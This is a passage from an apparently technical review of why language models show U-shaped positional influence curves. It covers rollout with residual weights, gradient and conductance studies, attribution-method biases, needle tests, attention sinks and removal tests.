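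With 24 layers and $\lambda = 0.05$, the formula gives the final token 29 percent of the influence and the first tenth of the text 19 percent. The second tenth has almost 10 percent, and the shares fall steadily to about 4 percent for the ninth. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the final token would have less than a ten-millionth of the influence, so residual connections alone do not guarantee a visible recency peak.

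The formula's U shape is lopsided. Influence falls from the first token to the second-last, which has the least, then jumps at the last. Chowdhury describes the middle as a dead zone where influence shrinks with $1/(H-1)!$, but that factor comes from the formula without residual connections. With them, the walks that move only once spread their influence evenly over the text, which keeps every position in the example above 37 percent of the uniform baseline.

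To test the formula, Chowdhury measured gradients in a 24-layer copy of Qwen2-0.5B with random weights, using inputs of 2,048 tokens. The rank correlation between theory and measurement was 0.99, but any curve that falls steadily over most of the text would score nearly as well. The Wasserstein distance between the two curves is more informative. It is the average distance, as a fraction of the text's length, that influence would have to move to turn one curve into the other. It was only 0.02, although $\lambda$ was fitted.

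Removing the rotary encoding (RoPE), which Qwen2 uses to represent position, made almost no difference to the curves, and the rank correlation between those with and without it was also 0.99. RoPE rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, but random vectors have no preferred direction, so rotating them changes nothing on average. Untrained GPT-2 models, which represent position differently, also had U-shaped curves. The recency peak before training therefore cannot come from a preference for nearby tokens built into RoPE. Trained queries and keys do have preferred directions, so RoPE may well contribute to the peak later.

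Qwen2's curve was still U-shaped after training. Across 200 texts from a question-answering dataset, the ratio of its highest point to its lowest was about 1,000, up from about 100 before training. The recency peak had also widened from one token to the last 10 to 15 percent of the text. Chowdhury concludes that standard training does not overcome the architecture's influence. But a tenfold change in the ratio is a large effect of training, and a model would be expected to develop a wider peak if it learned that recent words are usually the most useful. A model that started with a flat curve might have learned a similar peak.

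The score used for the comparison after training has the same weakness as the one in the study of hybrid models, because it differentiates the sum of all logits. This should hardly matter in an untrained network, because a token's position scales its effect on every logit by about the same factor, but training can break that relation.

Chowdhury suggests that the original shape might persist because the gradient that would teach a model to use middle tokens is weakened by the same factor as their influence. The model should therefore learn more slowly from them. This could matter for information found only in the middle of long texts. However, a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so it can apply much of what it learns near the ends of a text to the middle.

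### Measuring the weight of each layer

Whether a U shape survives in a deep model depends on how much weight attention gets, and Herasimchyk and colleagues measured this in trained models. Their rollout gives each layer $\ell$ its own weight $\lambda_\ell$:

$$R_\ell = (1-\lambda_\ell)\, I + \lambda_\ell A_\ell, \qquad P = R_H R_{H-1} \cdots R_1$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection, and $A_\ell$ contains the shares that each position takes from earlier positions through attention. The last row of $P$ is the predicted influence curve.

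They proved how three parts of the architecture affect this curve, using the combined share of influence from the first $k$ tokens, for any $k$. The causal mask shifts influence towards the start, so adding a layer never lowers this share. Residual connections shift influence towards the end, so a smaller $\lambda_\ell$ never raises the share. A positional encoding that favours recent tokens also shifts influence towards the end.

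The proofs assume that attention from later positions falls, overall, later in the text than attention from earlier positions. The averaged attention patterns of real models nearly met this condition. For models with ALiBi, at most one in a million comparisons violated it, and for models with RoPE, about 0.4 percent did.

Herasimchyk and colleagues also generalised the collapse theorem. Under similar assumptions about bounded weights, the sum of all the $\lambda_\ell$ determines whether an infinitely deep model collapses. All influence ends up at the first token if the sum is infinite, but every token keeps part of its own vector if it is finite. Even a constant weight of 0.01 eventually leads to collapse, while weights of $1/\ell^2$ do not, because their sum stays below 1.65.

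A real model has finitely many layers, so its sum is finite and the theorem doesn't determine whether its curve is U-shaped. The size of the sum still gives some information about the curve's shape. In the three-token example, two layers with a weight of 1/2 each and ten layers with a weight of 1/10 each have the same sum and similar curves.

To estimate $\lambda_\ell$ for a given text, Herasimchyk and colleagues compare the lengths of the vectors before and after attention:

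$$\lambda_\ell = \frac{\|X + a\| + \|a\| - \|X\|}{2\,\|X + a\|}$$

where $X$ is the old vector and $a$ the attention output, with lengths taken over all positions together. If $X$ has length 10 and $a$ has length 2, the weight is 0.17 when they point in the same direction, 0.11 when they are at right angles and 0 when they point in opposite directions. The estimate uses only the forward pass, so it does not depend on the gradients that the theory has to predict.

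Herasimchyk and colleagues could test this view directly in the five of their ten models that use ALiBi. They set the content-dependent part of the attention score to zero and kept the distance penalty, so the resulting rollout does not depend on which words are in the text. With RoPE, removing the content would also remove the information about position, so for the RoPE models they measured what each token adds to the attention output, using a score similar to ALTI, and averaged it over many texts.

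They compared the predictions with measured gradient curves for ten models on three text collections, giving 30 settings. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.62 for rollout without residual connections, 0.60 when those connections had a fixed weight of one half, and 0.09 when they had their measured weights. In a text of 256 tokens, that is about 158, 153 and 23 positions. In some of the best results, attention ignored content completely. For Falcon, an open model with seven billion parameters, the distance was between 0.02 and 0.05 on all three collections.

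The drop from 0.62 to 0.09 partly reflects a poor baseline. Rollout without residual connections puts most influence near the first token, so its Wasserstein distance from the real influence mainly measures how far that influence lies from the start on average. A flat curve would be a tougher baseline. Its average position is halfway through the text, so if the real average is about 62 percent of the way through, the flat curve could be only slightly more than 0.12 away. Missing the U shape would add only moderately to the distance.

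The architecture's predicted contribution also depends on the formula for $\lambda_\ell$, which theory does not determine. A simpler version, which divides the length of the attention output by the sum of the two lengths, raised the average distance from 0.10 to 0.24 on one collection. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, the distance rose from 0.12 to 0.48. But the simpler version did better for three of the five ALiBi models.

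Longer texts gave similar results. At 2,048 tokens, the distance was 0.04 to 0.12 for models with RoPE and 0.07 to 0.16 for models with ALiBi. However, for the seven-billion-parameter versions of BLOOM and MPT, the measured weights had almost no advantage over a fixed weight of one half. The measured weights also did better in a blank-out test, which sets embeddings to zero. Both text lengths are far shorter than the million-token windows of current models.

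### Changing the balance in a trained model

If the weights determine the curve, changing the weights should change the curve predictably. Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied every attention output in six trained models by 0.8 or 1.2 and left the residual path unchanged. Weaker attention should shift influence from the first 26 positions to the last 26, and stronger attention should do the reverse. They calculated the predictions from measurements made before the change.

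All 24 comparisons went in the predicted direction, although four of the confidence intervals included zero. The predicted sizes were much less accurate. With weaker attention, the last 26 positions' share was predicted to rise by 8.9 percentage points in MPT and 6.0 in Falcon, but it rose by only 1.6 and 0.2. Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute such gaps to attention in later layers, which also changes in response to the altered vectors but is held fixed in the prediction.

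The 24 comparisons are also not independent. In a short text, much of the influence lost at one end tends to shift to the other, and strengthening attention tests the same relation as weakening it. The results are still better evidence of causation than a resemblance between two curves, because they come from changing the models. They support the direction of the residual effect but not its calculated strength.

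### What remains when the words are scrambled

If the architecture determines the curve, shuffling a text's words should hardly affect it. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, tested this on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. They moved a ten-word window through each text one word at a time, so each analysed word occupied each of the ten positions once. The tendency of certain words to come first or last therefore could not cause differences between positions.

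Rahimi and colleagues used layer conductance, which extends integrated gradients to the vectors inside the network. It estimates how much the vector at each position in a given layer contributes to the logit of the next word. For each layer, they averaged the scores into a profile over the ten positions. They compared profiles from eight texts, including stories, encyclopedia articles and scientific abstracts, with those from a scrambled copy of one story. The correlations were above 0.99 in every model. They found the same stability with windows of 50 words.

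Any two ten-position profiles with the same tall peak at the end will correlate strongly, so the correlation could hide smaller differences. Function words such as "the" and "of" did have a larger share of their influence at recent positions, while content words such as nouns and verbs had a larger share at early ones. Even so, the meaning of the text does not easily explain why the overall shape persists, since scrambling destroys most of that meaning.

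Rahimi and colleagues also take the stability as evidence that the pattern does not come from the scoring method, but a method that always overstated the influence of certain positions would do so for scrambled text too. The windows are too short to show what happens over thousands of tokens. The main profiles also cannot separate position from distance, because all their windows have ten words.

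One of their results seems to contradict the collapse theorem. In early layers, the last fifth of the positions had 30 to 40 percent of the conductance, and this share rose steadily with depth until the last word had almost all of it. The share of the first positions declined, although according to Wu and colleagues, depth should favour the first token.

The theorem describes where the information in a layer's vectors originally came from, whereas conductance measures which of those vectors the prediction still depends on. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the vector at the final position, so this vector must have all the conductance, even if all of its information came from the first word.

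### Why a U shape is not inevitable

The causal mask and residual connections make a U shape possible but do not guarantee one. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a counterexample that has both, with three tokens. The second token attends 99 percent to itself and 1 percent to the first. The third attends 98 percent to the second and 1 percent each to the first and itself. If many thin layers apply this pattern with a total attention weight of 2, the first, second and third tokens have 2, 84 and 14 percent of the influence, so the middle token has the most.

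In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) reach the same conclusion for a more complete model. They treat the stack of layers as a continuous process and keep the feed-forward layers and the full vectors, which rollout leaves out. Their influence score is the squared length of the gradient of the training loss at each position, averaged over the data and divided by its total. Squaring makes peaks more pronounced than in a curve of unsquared gradient norms.

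The architectural explanation for primacy is that the causal mask gives early tokens more routes to the output, because more positions come after them. But the effects along these routes are vectors, which can cancel. Rollout cannot represent cancellation because its shares are never negative. Huan and Yuan therefore prove primacy only under conditions that rule out cancellation and limit the influence of tokens in the middle.

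For recency, they show that the residual path can preserve a strong dependence on the final positions but does not create one. Their training loss averages over predictions at all positions, so it need not depend most on the end of the text. An influence curve for a single next-word prediction starts only from the final position, so the residual path directly favours the last token. Chowdhury derives the density for this second case, in an idealised untrained network, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

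Training data can also override the architecture's positional bias. When Wu and colleagues trained a small network with RoPE on sequences whose correct item was always in the middle, its test accuracy was 54 percentage points higher for the middle position than for the first. When the correct item was equally often first or last in training, accuracy was high at both ends and low in the middle.

With evenly distributed training data, this U shape appeared only in a deep network with RoPE. These results show that training can still change positional bias a great deal in a network with a causal mask and residual connections. However, they measure task accuracy in very small networks, so they do not show how an influence curve would change in a language model. Wu and colleagues suggest that large models may learn a similar bias from natural language, which often puts important information at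 the beginning or end.

### Are the residual weights part of the architecture?

Chowdhury calls Herasimchyk and colleagues' argument partly circular because they measured the residual weights in fully trained models. If training sets the weights and the weights produce the U shape, the curve may reflect what the model has learned.

Herasimchyk and colleagues can reply that they never fitted the weights to the curve. They measured the weights using only the lengths of vectors in the forward pass, and the rollout could have failed to match the gradients. They can therefore answer the suspicion that the agreement was built in. But the weights still depend on training, which changes the lengths of both the old vectors and the attention outputs.

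The disagreement arises partly because "architectural" can mean either independent of the text's content or independent of training. The ALiBi results suggest that a trained model's average curve can be U-shaped even if its attention ignores a particular text's content. The experiments with random weights show that the curve can be U-shaped without training. Neither result establishes how much of a trained model's curve would remain if training had set the residual weights differently. One could estimate this by putting an untrained copy's weights into the rollout and comparing the predicted curve with the trained model's. A large mismatch would mean that training determines much of the shape, even if the content of individual texts does not.

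### Document boundaries and the effect of averaging

Training also adds features that no theory based on position alone can predict. Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without markers between them, so the subject changed at the same positions in all 200 sequences. The untrained Qwen2 model had a smooth curve, but after training the curve had sharp spikes at the boundaries, which the model could detect only from the content. In a separate training run on 50 documents, spikes appeared within about 50 steps.

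Chowdhury points out that the broad U shape remained underneath the spikes. But the spikes were visible in the average only because the boundaries were in the same places in every input. If the excerpts had varied in length, averaging would have spread the spikes along the curve. Ordinary documents change subject at different points, so an average over them can look smooth even if the model reacts strongly to every change.

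This is a more general problem for the architectural view, because averaging over texts removes the influence of content by design. Suppose one decisive token has 70 percent of the influence in every text and is equally likely to be at any position. The other 30 percent follows the U shape of the three-token example with half residual weight. Averaged over many texts, the beginning, middle and end would have 33, 30 and 37 percent of the influence. The curve would still be U-shaped, and a theory that ignored content could explain its shape, even though content determined most of the influence in every text.

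Herasimchyk and colleagues set out to explain the systematic part of the curve, and averaging suits that purpose. But a close match with an average curve is weak evidence of which parts of a particular contract or novel a model depends on. It would also be useful to report how much of the variation between tokens within individual texts the average curve explains. If it explained most of the variation, position would matter more than content even for a single document. If it explained only a few percent, the U shape could still be a real product of the architecture, but it would have little bearing on how the model handles any one text.

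## The view that the scoring method itself misplaces influence

Whether an influence curve reflects the text or the architecture matters only if the scores behind it are accurate. If a scoring method overstates the influence of tokens at some positions, the curve gets a slope or a peak that does not come from the model. This error is hard to detect in ordinary text because nobody knows each token's true influence, so researchers have built cases in which they know, or think they know, what the scores should be.

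### A password in a long text

*The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the needle test to evaluate the influence scores themselves. The prompt starts with instructions for a chatbot and ends with a question about the password to "the zone of Hagazin". In between is a long stretch of unrelated prose with one sentence that gives the password as "Yin", which the model cannot know from its training. After checking that the model answered correctly, Zhang and colleagues scored every input token for its influence on the answer.

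They argue that the unrelated prose has no causal effect on the answer, so a correct score should fall entirely on the instructions, the password sentence and the question. The share that does is the hit ratio:

$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{total score of instructions, password sentence and question}}{\text{total score of all tokens}}$$

The main tests applied seven methods to Llama-2-7B. Four were gradient norm, gradient × input, attention rollout and AT2. Of the other three, AtMan alters the attention to a token and measures the effect on the output. TokenSHAP removes random groups of tokens and averages each token's effect. TDD translates the model's intermediate vectors into word probabilities and tracks how they change along the text. The table gives the hit ratios for all of these methods except rollout, and the chance level is the ratio when all tokens have equal scores.

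| Method | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores (chance) | 7.5% | 3.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Gradient norm | 11.5% | 8.2% | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| Gradient × input | 12.2% | 4.4% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| TDD | 15.6% | 10.8% | 7.3% | 3.4% |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 14.8% | 9.9% | 5.2% |
| AtMan | 19.9% | 16.7% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 18.3% | 12.3% | 6.6% |

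Beyond 2,000 tokens, several methods performed close to chance. Zhang and colleagues tried 10,000 tokens on Mistral-7B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and all of these methods put more than 94 percent of the influence on the unrelated prose. In one example scored with AT2, much of that influence fell on punctuation and on words such as "the" and "of".

### How much of the failure is arithmetic

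A misplaced share of 94 percent is weaker evidence against the scoring method than it seems. The chance level implies that only about 72 of the 10,000 tokens in the Mistral prompts were relevant, and the relevant tokens' share of the total score falls as irrelevant text is added. For a hit ratio of 90 percent, the average relevant token would have to score about 1,240 times as much as the average distractor. With the same number of relevant tokens in a 1,000-token prompt, it would have to score about 116 times as much.

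Dividing the average score of a relevant token by that of a distractor removes the effect of length. For Mistral-7B, the reported hit ratios give these contrasts:

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| AtMan | 3.3 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| AT2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 8.2 |

The hit ratio of AT2 fell from 20.4 to 5.6 percent over this range, yet its scores separated relevant tokens from distractors more than twice as well at the longest length as at the shortest. The gradient norm separated them poorly at every length, so length does not explain its failure. The results for Llama-2-7B fit the idea of a collapse better. Between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, the contrast fell from 5.7 to 3.7 for AT2 and from 2.3 to 1.2 for the gradient norm. But 4,000 tokens nearly fills Llama 2's context window, so the model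 itself may have performed worse, as well as the methods.

The assumption that the distractors have no effect is also doubtful. Each one takes a little attention that could have gone to the password, even if the answer stays "Yin". If each distractor had 1 percent of the effect of a relevant token, the distractors in a 10,000-token prompt would account for 58 percent of the true influence, and a perfectly accurate influence score would have a hit ratio of only 42 percent.

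The effect of irrelevant text on a model depends on what the text contains. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) distinguishes filler, which nobody could confuse with the needle, from hard distractors. It reports that accuracy at 128,000 tokens depends nonlinearly on the proportion of hard distractors. The prose about Maine is filler, so its effect is probably small, though a correct answer doesn't show that the effect is zero.

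A bigger limitation for influence curves is that Zhang and colleagues averaged their results over passwords placed between 10 and 90 percent of the way through the text, which hides where the misplaced influence lies. The hit ratio also counts the instructions at the start and the question at the end as correct, so a score that simply favoured both ends of any text would do well.

This makes the gradient norm's result puzzling. Other studies of trained transformers found high gradient norms at both ends of the input, but here the instructions, the password sentence and the question together received only 1.2 percent in the 10,000-token Mistral prompts. Rounding is one possible cause. Zhang and colleagues differentiate the probability of the answer, and when a model is nearly certain, those derivatives are close to zero. Low-precision arithmetic could then leave mostly noise spread over the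 whole text.

Pramanik and colleagues avoid the problem of length with a shorter test. They join a plausible but irrelevant passage to a second passage that contains the answer, and compare the influence assigned to each. But because the answer is always in the second passage, a score biased towards recent text does well on the test because of its bias. Running the test with the passages in both orders would expose this.

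### Attention Bias Optimization

Zhang and colleagues developed their own method from a prompt with three contradictory passwords. The model consistently answered with whichever one came first, so this positional effect comes from the model rather than from a score. They then added a positive number, or bias, to the attention scores of the second password sentence before softmax. As they increased the bias, the probability of the second password rose from about 14 to 40 percent, and the model changed its answer.

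Attention Bias Optimization (ABO) gives each input token $i$ a bias $\alpha_i$ of its own, which applies in every layer and attention head. It then searches for the biases that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = -\log p(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

where $y$ is the answer, $x$ the input and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. The first term falls as the answer becomes more probable. In the second, $\sigma$ turns each bias into a number between 0 and 1, so extra attention to any token adds to the penalty. A token keeps a high bias only if attending to it raises the probability enough to outweigh this. The learned biases serve as the influence scores. Finding them takes 50 to 200 optimisation steps for each prompt.

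On Llama-2-7B, ABO had a hit ratio of 41.8 percent at 1,000 tokens and 18.8 percent at 4,000. Zhang and colleagues report an overall gain of 10 to 30 percent, meaning percentage points. ABO beat the best older method for each model and length by 7.5 to 25 points. With Mistral at 10,000 tokens, the average relevant token scored 25 times as high as the average distractor, but the unrelated prose still received 85 percent of the total score.

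A higher hit ratio does not necessarily make ABO a better measure of influence. ABO finds the tokens to which more attention would help, and the model may have ignored some of them. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model had got 50 maths problems wrong by misreading or overlooking a word. When they raised the attention to that word by hand, the model solved 45 of them. In such cases ABO could give a high score to a word that had hardly affected the original answer. The penalty also favours scores concentrated on a few tokens, which the hit ratio rewards.

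Zhang and colleagues found better evidence for ABO when they deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from each document and had Qwen3-14B answer questions about the document. With 95 percent of the tokens deleted, accuracy was 51.2 percent for ABO, 36.2 percent for AT2 and 10.1 percent for the gradient norm. With half deleted, it was 81.7, 81.2 and 79.6 percent, compared with 45.5 percent when all tokens had equal scores. So the gradient norm, which had barely beaten chance in the password test, was still useful for identifying which half of a text the model didn't need.

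### Scores for a task with no answer

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained models to sort 20-token sequences into two classes that had been assigned at random. One dataset mixed the word "table", the word "the" and full stops. Another had only full stops and commas, and a third had different punctuation marks in random order. Each dataset had 8,000 training sequences and 1,000 test sequences. Since no position helps to predict the class, no position should score highest more often than the others.

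Kamp and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT (110 million parameters) and its recent successor ModernBERT (149 million) on every dataset, with different random seeds. They compared six methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, versions of both multiplied by the input, and two methods that alter the input and observe the output, LIME and Partition SHAP. For each sequence, they recorded only the highest-scoring token, then counted how often it came from each position and each token type.

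Three metrics compare these distributions. All use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

- **Consistency across seeds** is the average distance between copies of a model trained with different seeds.
- **Aggregate bias** is the distance between a method's pooled distribution and an even one. It includes any bias of the model as well as that of the method.
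- **Attribution bias** is the average distance between one method's distribution and those of the other five methods on the same model.

The models classified at chance level, as expected, but the scores were clearly higher at some positions than others. A randomisation test ruled out noise as the explanation for every combination of model, method and dataset. The plain gradient usually had the strongest position bias. On full stops and commas, its aggregate bias for ModernBERT was 0.66, with the highest-scoring tokens concentrated at the start. On the same models, the bias was only 0.07 for LIME and 0.16 for integrated gradients.

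The six methods showed different positional preferences even though they scored the same model on the same sequences. If the model were the only source of the bias, the preferences should have been the same, so at least some methods must add a bias of their own. An uneven distribution of scores would not be enough to show this, because a classifier trained on random labels still computes something from its input and might rely on the first token. The plain gradient differed most from the other methods in five of the six combinations of dataset and model.

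This reasoning has a gap because the methods do not all measure the same thing. A token can have a large gradient and contribute nothing, as "by" did in the earlier toy model, so two methods can disagree and both be correct. Disagreement therefore shows that the pattern depends on the method, but not which method is wrong. Agreement would not show that the methods are right, since several methods can share a bias. Kamp and colleagues found that the method whose position preferences differed most from the others' was always the one farthest from an even distribution. That is some reason to distrust outliers, though it would happen automatically if the other five methods were all close to even.

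The scores also favoured certain types of token. ModernBERT generally had less position bias than BERT but more of this lexical bias. Lexical bias can distort a positional curve too, if the favoured tokens are concentrated in one part of the text. For example, a method that overrates punctuation would overrate a contract's opening pages if they are full of numbered definitions.

In a second experiment, Kamp and colleagues had the models classify three-sentence texts in which either all or none of the sentences described a cause and its effect. Each set of sentences appeared in all six orders, so every sentence was first, second and third equally often. The models now classified almost perfectly, with F1 scores above 0.98, and the bias was mostly small. For ModernBERT, the aggregate bias was between 0.01 and 0.03 on texts without causal statements, and reached 0.11 on texts with them. BERT's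 scores were slightly biased towards the last sentence. These bias values are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because there were three positions instead of 20.

The results apply only partly to long-context language models. BERT and ModernBERT have no causal mask and produce one label for a whole text, and Kamp and colleagues looked only at the top token among 20. There is also no fixed bias to subtract from a curve, because the plain gradient favoured the start in ModernBERT, while position bias in BERT mostly appeared towards the end. The smaller bias on meaningful text is encouraging, since ordinary prose gives a language model plenty of information to base its predictions on. But in a document of 100,000 tokens, most tokens hardly matter for any one prediction, so most of the curve consists of weak scores. The experiment with random labels suggests that a method's positional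 bias can dominate weak scores.

A direct comparison on language models is more favourable to the gradient norm. Herasimchyk and colleagues also measured influence by blanking out embeddings, which requires no gradients. The resulting curves differed from the gradient curves by an average Wasserstein distance of 0.06, or about 15 positions in a text of 256 tokens. If the gradient norm had a large positional bias of its own at this length, the blank-out test would have to be biased in a similar way.

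### When the definition favours early tokens

Some scores have a positional slope that follows from their definition. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, scored tokens in three Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Within each layer, they add up a token's effects on the outputs at its own position and at every later one:

$$I_k = \sum_{j=k}^{L} \left\| \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial u_k} \right\|_F$$

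Here $u_k$ is the layer's input at position $k$, $y_j$ its output at position $j$ and $L$ the number of tokens. The subscript $F$ means the norm treats the entries of the matrix as one long vector. The score was designed for image models, whose classifier averages the outputs at all positions, so an effect on any output counts. Mabrok and Zafari write that the sum "solves the recency bias", because an early input whose effect has faded by the last output could still influence many earlier outputs.

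In a language model, only the top layer's output at the final position determines the next word. Outputs at earlier positions can matter in lower layers, because later layers may draw on them, but the sum counts them in full whether or not that happens. A single layer in which every effect shrinks by 1 percent per step shows the consequence. With 1,000 tokens that are all equally important when they enter, the scores are:

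| Position | Effect on the last output | Sum over all later outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00004 | 100 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 99 |
| 900 | 0.37 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

For the same layer and text, one column shows extreme recency and the other shows the reverse. The sum favours early tokens because they can affect more outputs, while the last token can affect only its own.

Mabrok and Zafari found that tokens of the prompt had more influence than tokens the model had generated. The ratio of late to early scores was between 0.75 and 0.97, which they take as a sign that the prompt is the main driver of the model's output. But generated tokens always come after the prompt, so they have fewer outputs left to affect. If a prompt of 15 tokens is followed by 30 generated ones, all equally important, the ratio is 0.87 when effects shrink by 20 percent per step and 0.73 when they shrink by 10 percent.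 The measured ratios could therefore arise even if the prompt had no special role.

The same paper also reports a strong recency bias, which seems to contradict this result. It bases this on a different comparison, in which prompts with the critical information at the end had a higher mean score than prompts with it at the beginning (282 against 254 in one of the larger models). These scores are averaged over all the tokens of a prompt and its continuation, so they do not show which tokens had the influence. The prompts also differed in wording. Neither comparison is good evidence of how far back Mamba draws information to predict its next word.

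Transformers have a similar problem when a system saves memory on long inputs by deleting the stored keys and values of tokens that have received little total attention. *AhaKV* (2025) proves that, under a causal mask, this total falls with position even if attention is not biased toward any token. With uniform attention in a text of 1,000 tokens, the first token would receive a total of 7.5, the middle one 0.7 and the last 0.001. The system would then tend to delete recent text only because of its position.

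*AhaKV* corrects this by summing attention from only a fixed number of recent tokens, so every candidate's total has the same number of terms. *EMS* (2024) argues that such a window favours recent text, because positional encodings make nearby tokens attend to each other more. The bias that *AhaKV* corrects would appear even in a model that treated all positions alike, while the one *EMS* describes reflects weights that the model really uses.

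### Attention sinks

Attention weights can be misleading even when every token has the same chance to receive attention. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of tokens that receive much attention but carry little information. In Llama and other widely used models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98 percent of heads. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* cites a 15-billion-parameter model that put 46.7 percent of its attention on the first token, and 83 percent in one layer.

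A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to one, so the head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. Putting it on a token with almost nothing to pass on is harmless. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the sink's value vector is typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head. If the sink takes half the attention but its value vector is a tenth as long as the rest, it supplies about 9 percent of the total length of the vectors that the head adds up. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes the result as close to a "no-op", a step that leaves the current token's vector almost unchanged.

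Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure what a token adds to the attention output by taking direction into account as well as length:

$$c_{ij} = a_{i,j}\, \frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\, \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

Here $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight, $\tilde v_j$ the value vector of token $j$ after the head's output matrix, and $o_i$ the attention output at position $i$. A token has a negative contribution if its value vector points against the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights explained 45 percent of the variation in the contributions of ordinary tokens, but only 8 percent for the first token.

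The sink matters to the model's predictions even though its contribution is small. When Cunningham and Cirone shrank the sink's value vectors towards zero in layers 2 to 30, the predictions became steadily worse. They suggest that the effects of many tiny attention weights on irrelevant tokens would otherwise add up, because the value vectors of ordinary tokens tend to point in similar directions. The sink's vector points slightly the other way and cancels some of this effect. If they are right, irrelevant text does affect the model's vectors, which is another reason to suspect that the distractors in the password test had some effect.

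The model can thus depend on having a sink without depending on the content of the text at that position. In many models the first token is a marker that the software adds before every text. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved this marker to position 16, and in Llama-3.2-3B a sink formed there from the first layer on. A peak at the first position of an attention-based curve may therefore come from the marker and provide no information about the document's opening words.

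Attention rollout magnifies the problem, because influence that reaches the first token never leaves it. Suppose every layer puts 46.7 percent of its attention on the first token, and rollout weights attention and the residual connection equally. After 24 layers, rollout gives that token 99.8 percent of the influence, whatever the text. This may be one reason rollout matched so poorly for Herasimchyk and colleagues until they used measured residual weights. A layer that attends mainly to a sink produces a short output vector, so weights based on measured vector lengths count that layer less.

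Sinks are also becoming less common in new models. A gate on the attention output lets a head contribute nothing without a sink, and in the 15-billion-parameter model it cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* could not reproduce this effect in models with about one million parameters. In those models, the size of the sink and the positional bias in recall also changed independently, so removing a sink may not make a model use its context more evenly. Removing it would still change the rollout curve substantially. If the first token received 4.8 percent of the attention in each of the 24 layers, its share of the rollout would be 44 percent instead of 99.8, even if the models with and without the gate used the text in the same way.

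## Do the scores agree with what happens when text is removed?

Removal tests check influence scores against the model's behaviour. They support the peak at recent tokens in the U-shaped gradient curves well, but how well they support the peak at the start depends on the kind of removal.

### What removal can and cannot confirm

Researchers mainly use four kinds of removal, which answer different questions:

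| Change to the text | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Keep only the most recent tokens | How much nearby text is enough |
| Mask or blank out one token | What the token adds to all the others |
| Delete one sentence | What the sentence adds to the rest of the text |
| Shuffle or replace distant text | Whether the order or choice of distant words matters |

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two standard checks. Comprehensiveness measures how much worse the output gets without the highest-scoring tokens, and sufficiency measures how well those tokens support the output on their own. The two can give different results. If a contract gives its end date on pages 3 and 40, page 3 is enough to answer a question about the date, but the model can still answer from page 40 if page 3 is removed.

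A change in the output is easier to interpret than no change, though it can overstate a token's importance. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, treat the losses they measure after removal as upper bounds, because a model trained on damaged text would probably perform better on it. Cutting text just before the predicted word also leaves a broken sentence, so part of the recency peak in a single-token removal curve may come from broken grammar. For this reason, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* blanks out a whole supporting paragraph or review in two of its tests.

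If removing text leaves the output unchanged, the text may be irrelevant, or the model may have the same information from elsewhere. Flemings, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models*, score a stretch of text by how much removing it changes the log-probability of the next token. They point out that a low score can mean the model relied on the remaining text or on what it learned in training. For example, a document that gives the capital of France could score close to zero if the model learned that fact in training.

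### From 200 tokens to 64,000

Khandelwal and colleagues studied LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling before transformers. They shortened the context until perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose by 1 percent, which happened at about 150 tokens for newspaper text and 250 for Wikipedia. Shuffling everything beyond the nearest 50 tokens had almost no effect on perplexity, but replacing those words with random text raised it. The models seemed to use distant words as a rough guide to the topic.

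Transformer-XL, the 2019 model whose segment memory XLNet adopted, extended this range. According to *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021), it learned dependencies 80 percent longer than recurrent networks and 450 percent longer than ordinary transformers. These figures imply that recurrent networks reached about three times as far as ordinary transformers. One likely reason is that ordinary transformers read text in separate segments. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) notes that the first token of a segment then has no context, and the average token has only half a segment.

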